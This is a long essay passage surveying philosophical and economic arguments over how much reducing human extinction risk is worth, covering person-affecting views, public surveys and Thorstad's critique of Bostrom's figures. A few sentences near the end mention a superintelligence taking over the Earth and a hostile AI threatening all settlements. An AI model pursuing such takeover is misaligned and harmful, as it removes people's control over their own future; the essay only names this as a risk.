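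Frick combines the asymmetry with the claim that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. He points to its capacities for reasoning, morality, art and science. Since the value belongs to humanity and not to each extra person, it gives people a reason to keep humanity going but no reason to make it bigger. Similarly, someone might want a language to survive without thinking that twice as many speakers would make it twice as valuable.

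Fanciullo argues in *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024) that views like Frick's will inevitably face conflicts between humanity's final value and other things that matter. Suppose humanity could survive only if everyone born from now on had a life slightly worse than no life at all. If humanity's final value outweighs welfare, people should create billions of unhappy lives to keep the species going. If welfare outweighs final value, then final value is at most one consideration among others. Frick can accept the second answer fairly easily, but he then has to say how much weight final value has.

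The weight matters in deciding how much to spend. The table shows roughly what each view implies for Bostrom's cut in risk of one part in a hundred million (10⁻⁸), and whether a future with ten times as many people would change the answer.

| View | Value of the 10⁻⁸ cut | If the future were ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism, Earth only | 100 million lives | Ten times as valuable |
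| Finneron-Burns | A tiny benefit to each living person | No change |
| Lenman | About 80 lives, plus the plans and attachments of the living | No change |
| Adams | More than 80 lives, by an unstated amount | More only if shared projects would get further |
| Scheffler | More than 80 lives, by an unstated amount | Little change, since present projects don't depend on the remote future |
| Frick | 80 lives plus 10⁻⁸ of the value of humanity's survival | No change from numbers alone; a longer future might matter |

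Contractualists usually compare individual complaints without adding them up, so Finneron-Burns's view is less favourable to reducing extinction risk than it looks. Nobody has a strong claim to a programme that lowers everyone's risk of death by one in a hundred million, while a child who will die of malaria without a bednet has a much stronger claim to help.

Suppose Frick valued humanity's survival as much as the lives of all 8 billion people now living. The 10⁻⁸ cut in extinction risk would then be worth 160 lives instead of 80, and the most a donor should pay for it, based on the cost of saving a life with bednets, would rise from $320,000 to $640,000. To match Bostrom's 100 million lives, humanity's survival would have to be worth 10¹⁶ lives, and nothing in Frick's argument supports such a figure. But a cut of one percentage point would be worth at least 80 million lives to anyone who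 adds up deaths, so these views can support a great deal of work on existential risk while rejecting efforts with only a minute chance of preventing extinction.

### Where leaving out the unborn leads

The oldest objection to person-affecting views is the non-identity problem, which doesn't depend on extinction. Parfit describes a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child now, although she could give a child a much better start if she waited. Her choice seems bad for the child. But if she had waited, she would have had a different child, from a different egg and sperm. As long as the child she does have is glad to be alive, her choice hasn't made anyone's life worse.

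The non-identity problem applies to nearly every decision with long-term effects. Bostrom notes that any action with a significant effect on the future is very likely to change who is born, so typically no future person's welfare depends on it. If a government uses up natural resources and makes life in 2300 much poorer, the people of 2300 can't say they would have been better off otherwise. On a strict person-affecting view, there is therefore nothing wrong with the policy as far as they are concerned. Most people find that hard to believe, including many who are willing to ignore people who are never born.

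A defender can reply that if there are going to be people in 2300, it is better for them to be the happier ones, whoever they are. This fits Frick's comparison with promises, in which someone who is going to make a promise should make one they can keep. But the reply makes the view hard to keep consistent. There could be a future with no people, one with many people whose lives are worth 50 units each, and one with the same number of people whose lives are worth 80 each. If adding people makes no difference to value, the empty future is exactly as good as each of the other two. Those two should then be equally good, yet the defender has said that the one at 80 is better. To avoid the contradiction, the defender would have to deny that "exactly as good as" is transitive, so that two futures could each be exactly as good as a third without being exactly as good as each other.

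A more common view is that the empty future is neither better than, worse than nor equal to the other two. The Oxford philosopher John Broome pointed out that this sort of neutrality can cancel out real gains and losses, and extinction is a clear example. Suppose extinction would cost each of the 8 billion people now alive 100 units of welfare, or 8 × 10¹¹ in all. Shared among 10¹⁶ future people, that is 0.00008 units each. So if a unit counts the same whoever gets it, a future in which the living survive is as good as an imaginary one in which they die early but each later person has 0.00008 units more. The imaginary future differs from extinction only in having extra people, and on this view adding people makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Survival is therefore no better than extinction, even though it saves 8 billion lives.

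That is a very bad result for a view meant to count the living. The defender's best reply is to deny that gains to the living can be traded against gains to people who might never exist. This fits the spirit of the view, but the defender must then give up the idea that everyone who ever lives counts equally.

Nick Beckstead makes two further arguments. One concerns the other half of the asymmetry. Even a wonderful future would contain some miserable lives. If one life in a million were miserable, 10¹⁶ lives would include ten billion miserable ones, more than the number of people alive today. If those lives count against the future and the happy ones count for nothing, a painless extinction looks like a good thing. Some defenders of the asymmetry avoid this result by letting happy lives cancel out miserable ones, so that a future can be neutral but never good. But it is odd that happiness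 can make up for misery and yet be worth nothing when there is no misery to make up for.

The other argument addresses a compromise in which extra lives count for something, but less than the lives of existing people. Beckstead (2013) argues that this discount makes little difference when the future is large enough. If each extra life counts for a thousandth of a present one, the 10⁻⁸ cut in risk is still worth about 100,000 present lives on the Earth-only estimate. The modest conclusion holds only if extra lives count for almost nothing, and that assumption also makes a person-affecting view hard to defend.

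### The price of counting everyone

Total utilitarianism avoids all of these problems, but it implies the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with excellent lives worth 100 units each have a total welfare of 10¹² units. Two trillion people with lives worth one unit each have a total of 2 × 10¹², so total utilitarianism ranks their world higher, even though their lives are barely worth living.

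Small adjustments don't easily avoid this conclusion. Adding a great many people whose lives are just worth living to the ten billion excellent lives, without affecting anyone else, doesn't seem to make things worse. Redistributing welfare so that everyone is equal and the total is slightly higher then seems to be an improvement. Everyone is now worse off than the original ten billion were, and repeating the two steps leads to the enormous, drab population. Defenders of person-affecting views can stop the argument by denying that "not worse" carries over from one step to the next, but that relies on the same incomparability that caused problems above.

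Ordinary opinion doesn't seem to favour just adding up years of life. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes an unpublished survey of 198 British people, 69% of whom preferred a world of 2 million people living 100 years to one of 64 million living 75 years, even though the larger population has 24 times as many years of life. The preference began to reverse once people in the example were living 150 years, so the respondents did give some weight to numbers.

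Owen Clifton makes a related complaint in a paper summarised by Queen's University. A dystopia with enough people in it might contain more total happiness than a utopia. Utilitarians would then have more reason to postpone extinction for the sake of the dystopia than for the sake of the utopia, which seems backwards.

The repugnant conclusion doesn't undermine Parfit's own case for preventing extinction, but it does weaken claims about how large the loss would be. A person who thinks that a tenfold larger population isn't ten times better has no reason to accept that the loss grows in proportion when the estimate of future lives rises from 10¹⁶ to 10⁵², particularly if the extra lives might be mediocre.

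Since every option has an ugly implication, it would be strange to be certain of any of them. One way to handle the uncertainty is to give each moral view a probability and take the expected value across views. Suppose someone thinks it 90% likely that only living people count and 10% likely that total utilitarianism is true. The 10⁻⁸ cut in the chance of extinction is then worth 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 100,000,080 lives, or about 10 million. Almost all of that comes from total utilitarianism, which they think is probably false. Future people account for more of the total than living people unless the probability of total utilitarianism is below about one in a million.

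This argument is powerful, but it assumes that a life saved under one theory can be compared with a life added under another, and there is no agreed way to do that. The same reasoning also gives weight to views that count against humanity's survival. Suppose one in ten of 10¹⁶ future lives would be as bad as each of the other nine is good. Someone who gives 10% to the total view and 90% to the strict asymmetry, on which only the bad lives count, gets a weighted total of 8 × 10¹⁴ lives in favour of that future and 9 × 10¹⁴ against it. They should then hope, for the sake of future people, that humanity dies out.

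A person could instead act on the theory they find most likely, or divide their efforts between theories in proportion to their probabilities. Someone with 90% confidence in a person-affecting view would ignore future people under the first method and devote about a tenth of their efforts to them under the second. Moral uncertainty is a good reason to give future people some weight, but it doesn't by itself justify giving them nearly all the weight.

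### Discounting the future

Pure time discounting at a yearly rate, which Greaves and MacAskill reject, also reduces the value of the future. At 2% a year, a constant stream of welfare that lasts forever is worth about 50 times the first year's welfare. Bostrom's scenario of a billion people living on Earth for a billion years is then worth 50 billion years of life, or 500 million lives of a century each. His 10⁻⁸ reduction in existential risk saves the equivalent of five such lives. Making the future ten times longer adds almost nothing, though having ten times as many people alive at once still multiplies the value by ten.

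The usual objection to discounting future lives is that when someone lives is no more relevant to their importance than where they live. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a person in the year 850 should have cared more about one neighbour's life than about the lives of all 8 billion people alive today, which seems absurd. Person-affecting philosophers don't need a discount rate, since they leave out people who are never born, whether those people would have lived next year or in a million years.

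A better reason to discount later benefits is that people may not be around to enjoy them. In *The Paradox of Doom*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) study extinction risk as a source of impatience and find that acknowledging the risk reduces the incentive to prevent it. If people expect the world to end soon, they see less point in investing in the future, including in their own protection.

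*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who wants the best for society. The planner would give up a large share of consumption to avoid extinction in 100 years, especially if the planner is patient. To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption, and the discount rate, which reflects the planner's impatience, makes far less difference.

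### What the public thinks

Parfit thought that losing the last survivors is the greater part of the loss, and he guessed that most people would disagree. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) by asking people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said which difference was greater, the one between the first two outcomes or the one between the last two. Choosing the last two counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

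The researchers randomly assigned people to versions of the question. One was about zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile without killing them. In a third, the researchers told people to consider the long-term consequences and pointed out that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe. In the last, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness if it survived. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.

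| Group | Plain version | Zebras | Sterility | Long-term prompt | Very good future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,251 British adults | 23% | 44% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| 855 American adults | 19% | 35% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| 196 Oxford students | 37% | – | – | – | 77% |
| 71 people committed to reducing existential risk | 86% | – | – | – | 95% |

So Parfit guessed right about the plain version. Schubert and colleagues think that people focus on the victims and neglect what would come later. The results from the long-term prompt support this explanation, since the prompt more than doubled the share in both countries. The evidence about sterility is weaker because the American result wasn't significantly different from the plain version.

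The jump to 77% counts against the view that common sense gives no weight to future happiness, but that version changed several things at once. It described the future as long as well as good, and it added that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which Adams and Scheffler would mind as much as any utilitarian. Some people may also have imagined living in the utopia themselves. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked directly whether an extra happy person makes the world better. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint.

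For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed Americans and Chinese people in several studies between 2022 and 2024. In a sample of 185 Americans, the median answer was that the world should spend 11% of its income on reducing extinction risk. That is over $12 trillion a year, about 300 times the annual cost of Shulman and Thornley's package. Sixty-three percent agreed that reducing this risk should be the highest priority of governments and society.

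Those answers look much less impressive once people have to rank extinction against other issues. When 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% but said it would have to be 30% to become the top priority. In China the figures were 15% and 40%.

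Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds by asking half of a sample of 1,000 Americans to think first about a risk to a city of a million people. This lowered the median chance of extinction at which people would make preventing it the top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but they ranked extinction against other issues much as before. In another experiment with 568 people, some took a 10 to 15 minute course in expected value. Most of them learned the method, but the course had no effect on their priorities.

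The experiments don't show that the public has considered Bostrom's argument and rejected it, because the course taught people to multiply but didn't tell them to count 10¹⁶ future lives. Someone who counts only the living can multiply correctly and still put health care first. The answers are also rather unstable. On a scale from −3 (other issues first) to +3 (extinction first), the untreated group averaged +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, two months later.

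Surveys like these can't settle whether unborn people count, because most people could be wrong. They are more useful for checking arguments that appeal to what everyone supposedly believes. One extra paragraph changed so many answers that Narveson's followers can't assume the answers people gave without it are their considered views. Longtermists also can't dismiss the disagreement as inattention, since half of the British group and most of the American one still didn't find extinction uniquely bad after reading that it would leave humanity with no future. Public opinion matters more directly to a government that follows Shulman and Thornley's method, but it would be unwise to base a budget on the 11% figure when other Americans put health care, poverty and education well ahead of extinction.

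## How much future a reduction in risk saves when later risks remain

Even if every future life gets full weight, the value of a safety measure depends on how many of those lives it would save. Bostrom's Earth-only figure of 10¹⁶ lives assumes that humanity survives for a billion years after escaping catastrophe now. But humanity could escape an engineered plague this century and be wiped out in the next by a war, or by a technology that nobody has thought of yet. Stopping the plague would then save only the lives lived before that later disaster.

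The philosopher David Thorstad has developed this objection in the most detail. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he accepts total utilitarianism and expected value for the sake of argument. He concludes that reducing existential risk is probably worth much less than Bostrom thought, and that people who believe the present risk is high have the most trouble showing otherwise.

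### If every century is equally dangerous

Thorstad starts from a simple model taken from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, each century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and nothing after extinction has value. If the risk is 20%, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving one century, a 64% chance of surviving two, and so on. Multiplying each of these chances by *v* and adding the results gives the future an expected value of *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is 4*v* at this level of risk. At a risk of 0.1%, the expected value is 999*v*.

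Now suppose a safety programme removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and has no effect on later centuries. It raises the chance of surviving this century by *f* × *r*. Surviving this century is worth *v*/*r*, which is *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything after it. So the programme is worth

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The risk cancels out, so removing 1% of it is worth 0.01*v* whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%. When the risk is high, the programme removes more danger, but the future it protects is likely to be short. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only *v*, the value of one extra century.

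If a century contains 8 billion lives, 0.01*v* is 80 million, which is still a large number. But if only people alive now counted, removing 1% of a 20% risk would already save 16 million lives on average, so including all future people makes the programme only five times as valuable. Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ cut in risk would likewise save 400 lives instead of 80, far below his figure of 100 million.

An absolute cut does worse as the risk goes up. Taking one percentage point off the risk is worth 0.01 × *v*/*r*, which is 0.5*v* if the risk starts at 2% but only 0.05*v* if it starts at 20%. (The comparison is a little unfair, because one point is half of a 2% risk and is probably much harder to remove.)

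Growth makes the future more valuable, but it also means that a high risk weakens the argument more. If the next century is worth 2*v*, the one after it 3*v*, and so on, surviving this century is worth *v*/*r*², so removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *f* × *r* × *v*/*r*², or *fv*/*r*. Thorstad also tries quadratic growth, with later centuries worth 4*v*, 9*v* and so on. The table shows the value of removing 1% of this century's risk.

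| Risk per century | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.01*v* | 0.05*v* | 0.45*v* |
| 2% | 0.01*v* | 0.5*v* | 49.5*v* |
| 0.2% | 0.01*v* | 5*v* | 4,995*v* |
| 0.02% | 0.01*v* | 50*v* | 500,000*v* |

Someone who raises their estimate of the risk from 0.2% to 20% should therefore value the programme 100 times less under linear growth, and about 11,000 times less under quadratic growth. Thorstad writes in *High Risk, Low Reward* that many people in this debate "may have been arguing on behalf of their opponents". Campaigners for more spending on existential risk usually stress how high the risk is, but in these models a higher risk makes the spending less worthwhile.

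The reversal doesn't affect the insurance argument. If only living people count, removing 1% of a 20% risk saves a hundred times as many of them as removing 1% of a 0.2% risk. High estimates of risk therefore support Shulman and Thornley's budget, and Thorstad accepts that some measures may justify their cost through their benefits to people now alive.

Thorstad also considers programmes with lasting effects. Removing all risk for the next ten centuries adds only 10*v*, because humanity then faces the same danger as before. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century is worth 0.56*v*, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45*v*. Few people would expect a government's actions today to still be lowering the risk in a million years.

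Much faster growth is a better answer to Thorstad. In the online discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one reader objects that a civilisation with access to the sun's energy might soon be worth at least a billion times as much per century as ours, and then level off. If it reaches that level in the fourth century and the risk stays at 20% per century, removing 1% of this century's risk is worth about 5 million *v*, even though humanity will probably die out within a thousand years. Thorstad replied that he hadn't considered this pattern of growth. His objection is therefore strongest against people who want to avoid speculating about space, as Bostrom does in the Earth-only estimate.

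### Three mistakes in published estimates

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) examines other writers' published figures. (The paper appeared in *Ethics* a year later as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.) He thinks these writers describe cuts in the total risk over all future time as if they were small changes in today's risk, ignore the other dangers humanity faces, and confuse the number of people a place could support with the number likely to live there.

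Bostrom's billion years on Earth is 10 million centuries. If the existential risk in each century is *r*, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, where *n* is 10 million. At a risk of one in ten million per century, the chance is about 37%. At one in a million it is about one in 22,000, and at one in 100,000 it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Ord's one-in-six risk would have to fall by a factor of more than a million, and stay that low, for humanity to have a 37% chance of surviving the billion years.

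In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)*, Thorstad concludes that Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk is larger than it looks, and calls Bostrom's claim "badly misleading", though not strictly false. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting the full billion years, the risk per century would have to be about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6), roughly 100,000 times lower than many estimates of the present risk. Keeping the risk that low would also take extraordinary cooperation between generations. If one generation runs a 10% risk, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk at all to bring the average down to one in a million.

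Calling Bostrom's calculation a mistake is a bit harsh, because it is right if nearly all the danger lies in this century. In that case, reducing this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ raises humanity's chance of surviving the whole billion years by about 10⁻⁸. But if every century is as dangerous as this one, the same reduction saves a few hundred lives in expectation. Bostrom needs a separate argument that later centuries will be safe, because his multiplication doesn't establish it.

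To show the effect of other dangers, Thorstad recalculates an estimate that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie made in 2017. They assumed that $250 billion would remove 1% of the risk of a biological catastrophe, the same assumption Greaves and MacAskill made about pandemics. They also assumed that humanity would otherwise number 10 billion for a million years, so extinction would destroy 10¹⁶ years of life. They used three enormously different estimates of the risk. The table gives the cost of saving one year of life.

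| Biological risk per century | Published estimate | Total risk 20%, cut lasts for ever | Total risk 20%, cut lasts one century | Total risk 1%, cut lasts one century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13 to $0.50 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 | $25 to $50 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million | $3,000 to $150,000 |

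(Two figures in the first row differ from Thorstad's, which don't follow from the formulas: he has $5 for $0.50 and $13 for $25.)

Thorstad compares these costs with about $100 per year of life for the best global health charities. Most of the published estimates are lower than that, but almost none of those that assume a 20% total risk are. The one-century columns are the fairer comparison, since Millett and Snyder-Beattie's formula covers the catastrophes of a single century. Several of the recalculated figures would still be acceptable to the many governments that pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life. All of these costs depend on the guess that $250 billion buys a 1% reduction in risk. If it bought 10%, each cost would fall to about a tenth.

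Other risks also lower the estimates of how many people are still to come. With a billion people on Earth and a 20% risk per century, Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives fall to 4 billion. At 1% they fall to about 100 billion, and at 0.1% to about a trillion. Thorstad gets much larger numbers for space, such as 4 × 10¹⁹ lives in the solar system at a 20% risk, but only because he generously assumes the population is spread evenly over time, which puts 10¹⁹ people in the first century.

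Population forecasts suggest that the number of future people is smaller still. Fertility has fallen from over 5 children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and most demographers expect the world's population to peak this century and then decline. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if nothing kills humanity first. By contrast, MacAskill imagined 50 million billion people over 500 million years.

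If these projections are right, the difference in value between preventing extinction and preventing smaller disasters is fairly small. The economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden find that a war or famine that permanently lowered the population might do a hundredth to a tenth as much damage as extinction. In the models they use, a disaster that also destroys factories and farmland has a more lasting effect on population than a plague with the same death toll.

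Forecasts of this kind are useful for a century or two, but they are poor evidence about the next million years. Thorstad considers the objection that groups with many children will eventually make up most of humanity. He replies that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that children often don't copy their parents' family size. But a group of a million people that grew by 0.5% a year would number 8 billion in about 1,800 years. One group that kept its habits would be enough to overturn the forecast, and 1,800 years is very short compared with the periods in this debate. The forecasts also don't cover conscious computer programs, which, as Thorstad notes, someone might design to value expansion.

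### Tarsney's model of a growing civilisation

Some critics of longtermism argue that people can't predict the effects of their actions far enough ahead for those effects to guide what they do. Christian Tarsney calls this the epistemic challenge, and he measures its strength with a model that Thorstad describes in detail. In the model, a charity can spend $1 million on health and gain 10,000 years of healthy life for certain, or it can spend the money on slightly raising the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years.

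If humanity survives, it expands from Earth in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. Earth provides 6 billion years of healthy life annually, and each settled star adds 300 million. But each year there is a probability, *r*, of an event that cancels whatever difference the $1 million made, such as humanity going extinct anyway.

Tarsney finds that the money does more good when spent on survival if *r* is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% a century. His numbers imply that $1 million raises the chance of survival by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions about AI safety imply an increase about 500,000 times larger, which would make spending on survival do more good even if *r* were much higher.

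The result is very sensitive to *r* because the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. Once the stars account for most of the value, the value of survival is proportional to 1/*r*⁴, so a tenfold lower risk makes survival 10,000 times more valuable. Thorstad thinks settlers would stay on a new planet until it became crowded, which he guesses would take a thousand years. With about five light years between stars, they would expand 20 times more slowly than Tarsney assumes. At that speed, the risk must be below 0.145% a century for survival to be the better use of the money.

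But the same sensitivity helps Tarsney's case when people are unsure about *r*. Suppose they think there is a 99% chance that the risk is ten times his original threshold and a 1% chance that it is a tenth of it. The lower risk would make the survival project worth 10,000 times as much as the health project, so even a 1% chance of it makes the survival project about 100 times better on average. In the discussion of *Extinction risk and longtermism*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell praises Tarsney for considering this kind of uncertainty and complains that Thorstad doesn't.

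### If the danger is temporary

Existential risk may not stay constant. Sagan suggested in *Pale Blue Dot* that many civilisations pass through a "time of perils", in which they acquire powerful technology before they learn to control it. Some destroy themselves and the rest become safe. On this hypothesis, the risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period.

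The hypothesis greatly changes the result. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000*v*. Removing 1% of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by 0.002, so the programme is worth 20*v*, compared with 0.01*v* if the risk stays at 20%. At 8 billion lives per century, 20*v* is 160 billion lives.

Thorstad accepts this but points out that the dangerous period has to be short and the later risk very low. The table shows what removing 1% of this century's risk is worth if the risk stays at 20% for some number of centuries and then falls.

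| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2*v* | 0.16*v* | 0.09*v* | 0.04*v* | 0.01*v* | 0.01*v* |
| 0.1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.8*v* | 0.3*v* | 0.04*v* | 0.01*v* |
| 0.01% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8*v* | 3*v* | 0.3*v* | 0.01*v* |

If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity has about one chance in 70,000 of surviving it, so how safe the world is afterwards hardly matters. The later safety also has to be uninterrupted. If the risk falls to 0.01% but returns to 20% in one century out of every hundred, the programme is worth about 1*v* instead of 20*v*.

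### Why the risk might fall

Sagan and Ord both hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad complains that neither explains how this would happen or why it would reduce risk by the amount required. On unity, for example, he argues that a country with 5% of the world's people already bears a twentieth of the loss from extinction, and India and China each have over 15%. A united world would therefore have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction as a country with at least 5% of the world's people has now. That is a good point about motives, but risk might fall by much more than a factor of 20 if, for example, a treaty ended a dangerous arms race.

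Thorstad considers the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument the best one. As people get richer, they value additional consumption less and survival more, so they should move workers and research from producing goods to producing safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk grows with consumption and shrinks with spending on safety. Under some conditions, risk rises for a while, then falls towards zero so quickly that humanity has a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

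Thorstad doubts that consumption causes most of the danger. Consumption does cause climate change, but the larger risks in Ord's list come from new technology, and safety research can itself produce dangerous technology. For example, a system that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, but Shulman and Thornley argue that each country prefers to leave that work to others.

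Settling space would protect humanity from disasters that destroy one planet. But Ord puts the risk from nature at only one in 10,000 this century, and Thorstad doubts that a superintelligence able to take over the Earth would be defeated by "a few stubborn Martian colonists". If ten settlements each faced an independent 20% risk every century, and survivors always rebuilt the ones that were lost, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be about one in ten million, which is the level of risk Bostrom's billion years requires. If there were also a 0.1% risk each century of something that reaches all of them, such as a hostile AI, the total risk would be at least 0.1% however many settlements there were. Great distances between settlements would help, because no threat can travel faster than light, but Thorstad thinks it would take many millennia to spread out that far.

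Humanity might also run out of dangerous things to invent. Participants in the online discussion of Thorstad's paper suggest that there may be a limited number of important technologies, so a civilisation that survives them all has little left to fear. Thorstad expects the opposite, because if new technology made the present dangerous, much more powerful technology might well make the future worse. Nobody knows how many dangerous inventions remain. Even if there are none, people could still misuse the old ones, so the argument works only if there is also some defence against existing weapons.

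The broadest list of defences comes from Carl Shulman, quoted in *Time of perils* (2022). He expects cheap detection and sterilisation to stop plagues, local production to help societies recover from disruption, and AI that shares human goals to block AI that doesn't. He adds that AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Unlike better institutions or a colony on Mars, such AI could plausibly reduce the risk quickly and keep it low.

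Thorstad leaves this argument out because he thinks it is too complicated for one paper. That is a big gap because Ord regards AI as the largest risk this century, and AI is also the strongest reason to expect safety afterwards. But the argument works only if the AI serves good ends, since a police system that nobody can remove could also make a tyranny permanent.

Some participants in the discussion argue from humanity's survival so far instead. The risk can't always have been 20% a century, because the chance of *Homo sapiens* surviving 3,000 such centuries is about 10⁻²⁹¹. So if it is 20% now, it has risen sharply, and it could stay high or fall again. One participant sees no reason to consider a permanent rise much more likely than a temporary one. Another replies that the risk could also rise and fall repeatedly, or drift at random, so a time of perils, in which a short danger is followed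 by lasting safety, is only one of many possible patterns. The past therefore gives little reason to expect a time of perils, though it gives some reason not to dismiss the possibility.

### How likely a time of perils has to be

Thorstad concluded that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false". Three years later, after Mathers (2025) asked in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* whether anyone had answered him, Bentham's Bulldog and Chappell each replied to Thorstad. Both accepted for the sake of argument that he might be right about the hypothesis, but denied that it mattered much.

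In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (2025) argues that Thorstad calculates expected value as though the most likely model were certainly true, when the calculation should include every model that deserves some credence. If there is a 1% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% after this century, the programme is worth at least 1% of 20*v*, or 0.2*v*. That is 20 times what it is worth if the risk stays at 20%, so the unlikely model accounts for most of the value. To avoid this result, Thorstad would have to show that a time of perils is extremely unlikely, or that some equally plausible possibility makes reducing the risk as harmful as a time of perils would make it beneficial.

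This account of expected value is correct, and Thorstad's 2022 paper doesn't answer it. With these figures, a time of perils contributes more to the expected value than constant risk does if its probability is above one in 2,000. If the later risk is one in 10 million, a probability above one in 2 million is enough.

A reader of Chappell's post argued that giving a time of perils a seemingly modest 10% chance can look as overconfident as giving it a chance of 10⁻²⁰, because it requires thinking there is a reasonable chance that the risk in some distant century will be tiny. The reader later withdrew the objection because the risk could fall gradually as humanity survives more centuries. If the risk in the *n*th century is proportional to 1/*n*, it is never absurdly low for that stage of history, yet the expected length of the future is infinite.

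The withdrawal may have been too quick, since the total grows extremely slowly. Suppose the risk is 1/5 this century, 1/6 in the next, 1/7 in the one after, and so on, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years. The expected future is only about 58 centuries. Removing 1% of this century's risk is worth about 0.15*v*, which is 15 times its value under constant risk but far below 20*v*. A gradual fall in risk therefore supports the argument only if later centuries are also more valuable. If the value of a century grows linearly, the same reduction is worth about 100,000*v*.

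Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, makes a point like Chappell's with much larger numbers. If Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² future lives has a 0.01% chance of being right, the expected number is 10⁴⁸, and a 10⁻²⁰ cut in risk adds 10²⁸ expected lives. If Thorstad's corrections made that cut 100 times less valuable, it would still add 10²⁶. Bentham's Bulldog also considers tiny chances of far larger or even infinite populations, but with infinite values every option can have the same expected value.

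Thorstad replied to Chappell and Bentham's Bulldog in *Epistemics (Part 10)* on 26 December 2025. He objects that they assign a non-negligible probability to the claims he disputes without offering substantial new evidence for them. He says anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes, such as one in which a dictator named Carol tortures every living being for a very long time. Nobody thinks this future should influence policy just because it would be so bad. According to Thorstad, the only way to exclude such cases is to argue about which futures are plausible.

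He also separates the time of perils hypothesis into four claims that must all be true: that the risk is now 10% to 20%, that it will fall sharply within a few centuries, that it will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and that it will stay low for a million or a billion years without exception. He sees no reason to assume that the probability that all four are true is near 1%, or even near 10⁻¹⁵.

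Chappell answered that he was explaining a principle, not defending the 1% figure, and that the Carol future is far less credible than a time of perils. He is right about the comparison, since people want to survive and will try to make themselves safe, while hardly anyone wants to be tortured. Thorstad's list is also stricter than the argument requires. If the risk is only 1% now and later falls to 0.01%, removing 1% of the current risk is still worth 1*v*. The fourth claim is the hardest to support, because no institution has lasted more than a tiny fraction of a million years.

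Thorstad's remaining objection is that defenders of longtermism repeatedly settle for a small probability that an assumption they need is true. They might accept only a 1% chance of a time of perils, then a 10% chance that the population doesn't shrink, then a 10% chance that total utilitarianism is true. Their case could survive any one of these concessions, but together they divide the expected value of reducing risk by 10,000. Thorstad calls his own strategy "shedding zeroes".

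How much that matters depends on the size of the original estimate. On the Earth-only estimate, Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk is worth 100 million lives, and still worth 10,000 after these three concessions. Two more concessions at 10% each would leave about 100 lives, hardly more than the 80 living people the reduction saves anyway. The estimate of 10²⁸ lives could remain large after many more concessions, but it relies on vast populations of computer minds and a reduction in risk of one part in 10²⁰.

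## Whether to act on tiny probabilities of vast value

Someone who accepts every figure in Bostrom's calculations may still not want to act on them, because the calculations multiply a vast number of lives by a chance so small that the act will almost certainly achieve nothing. The usual example of how this reasoning can go wrong is a story that Bostrom (2009) tells in *Pascal's mugging* as a dialogue between a mugger and the mathematician Blaise Pascal.

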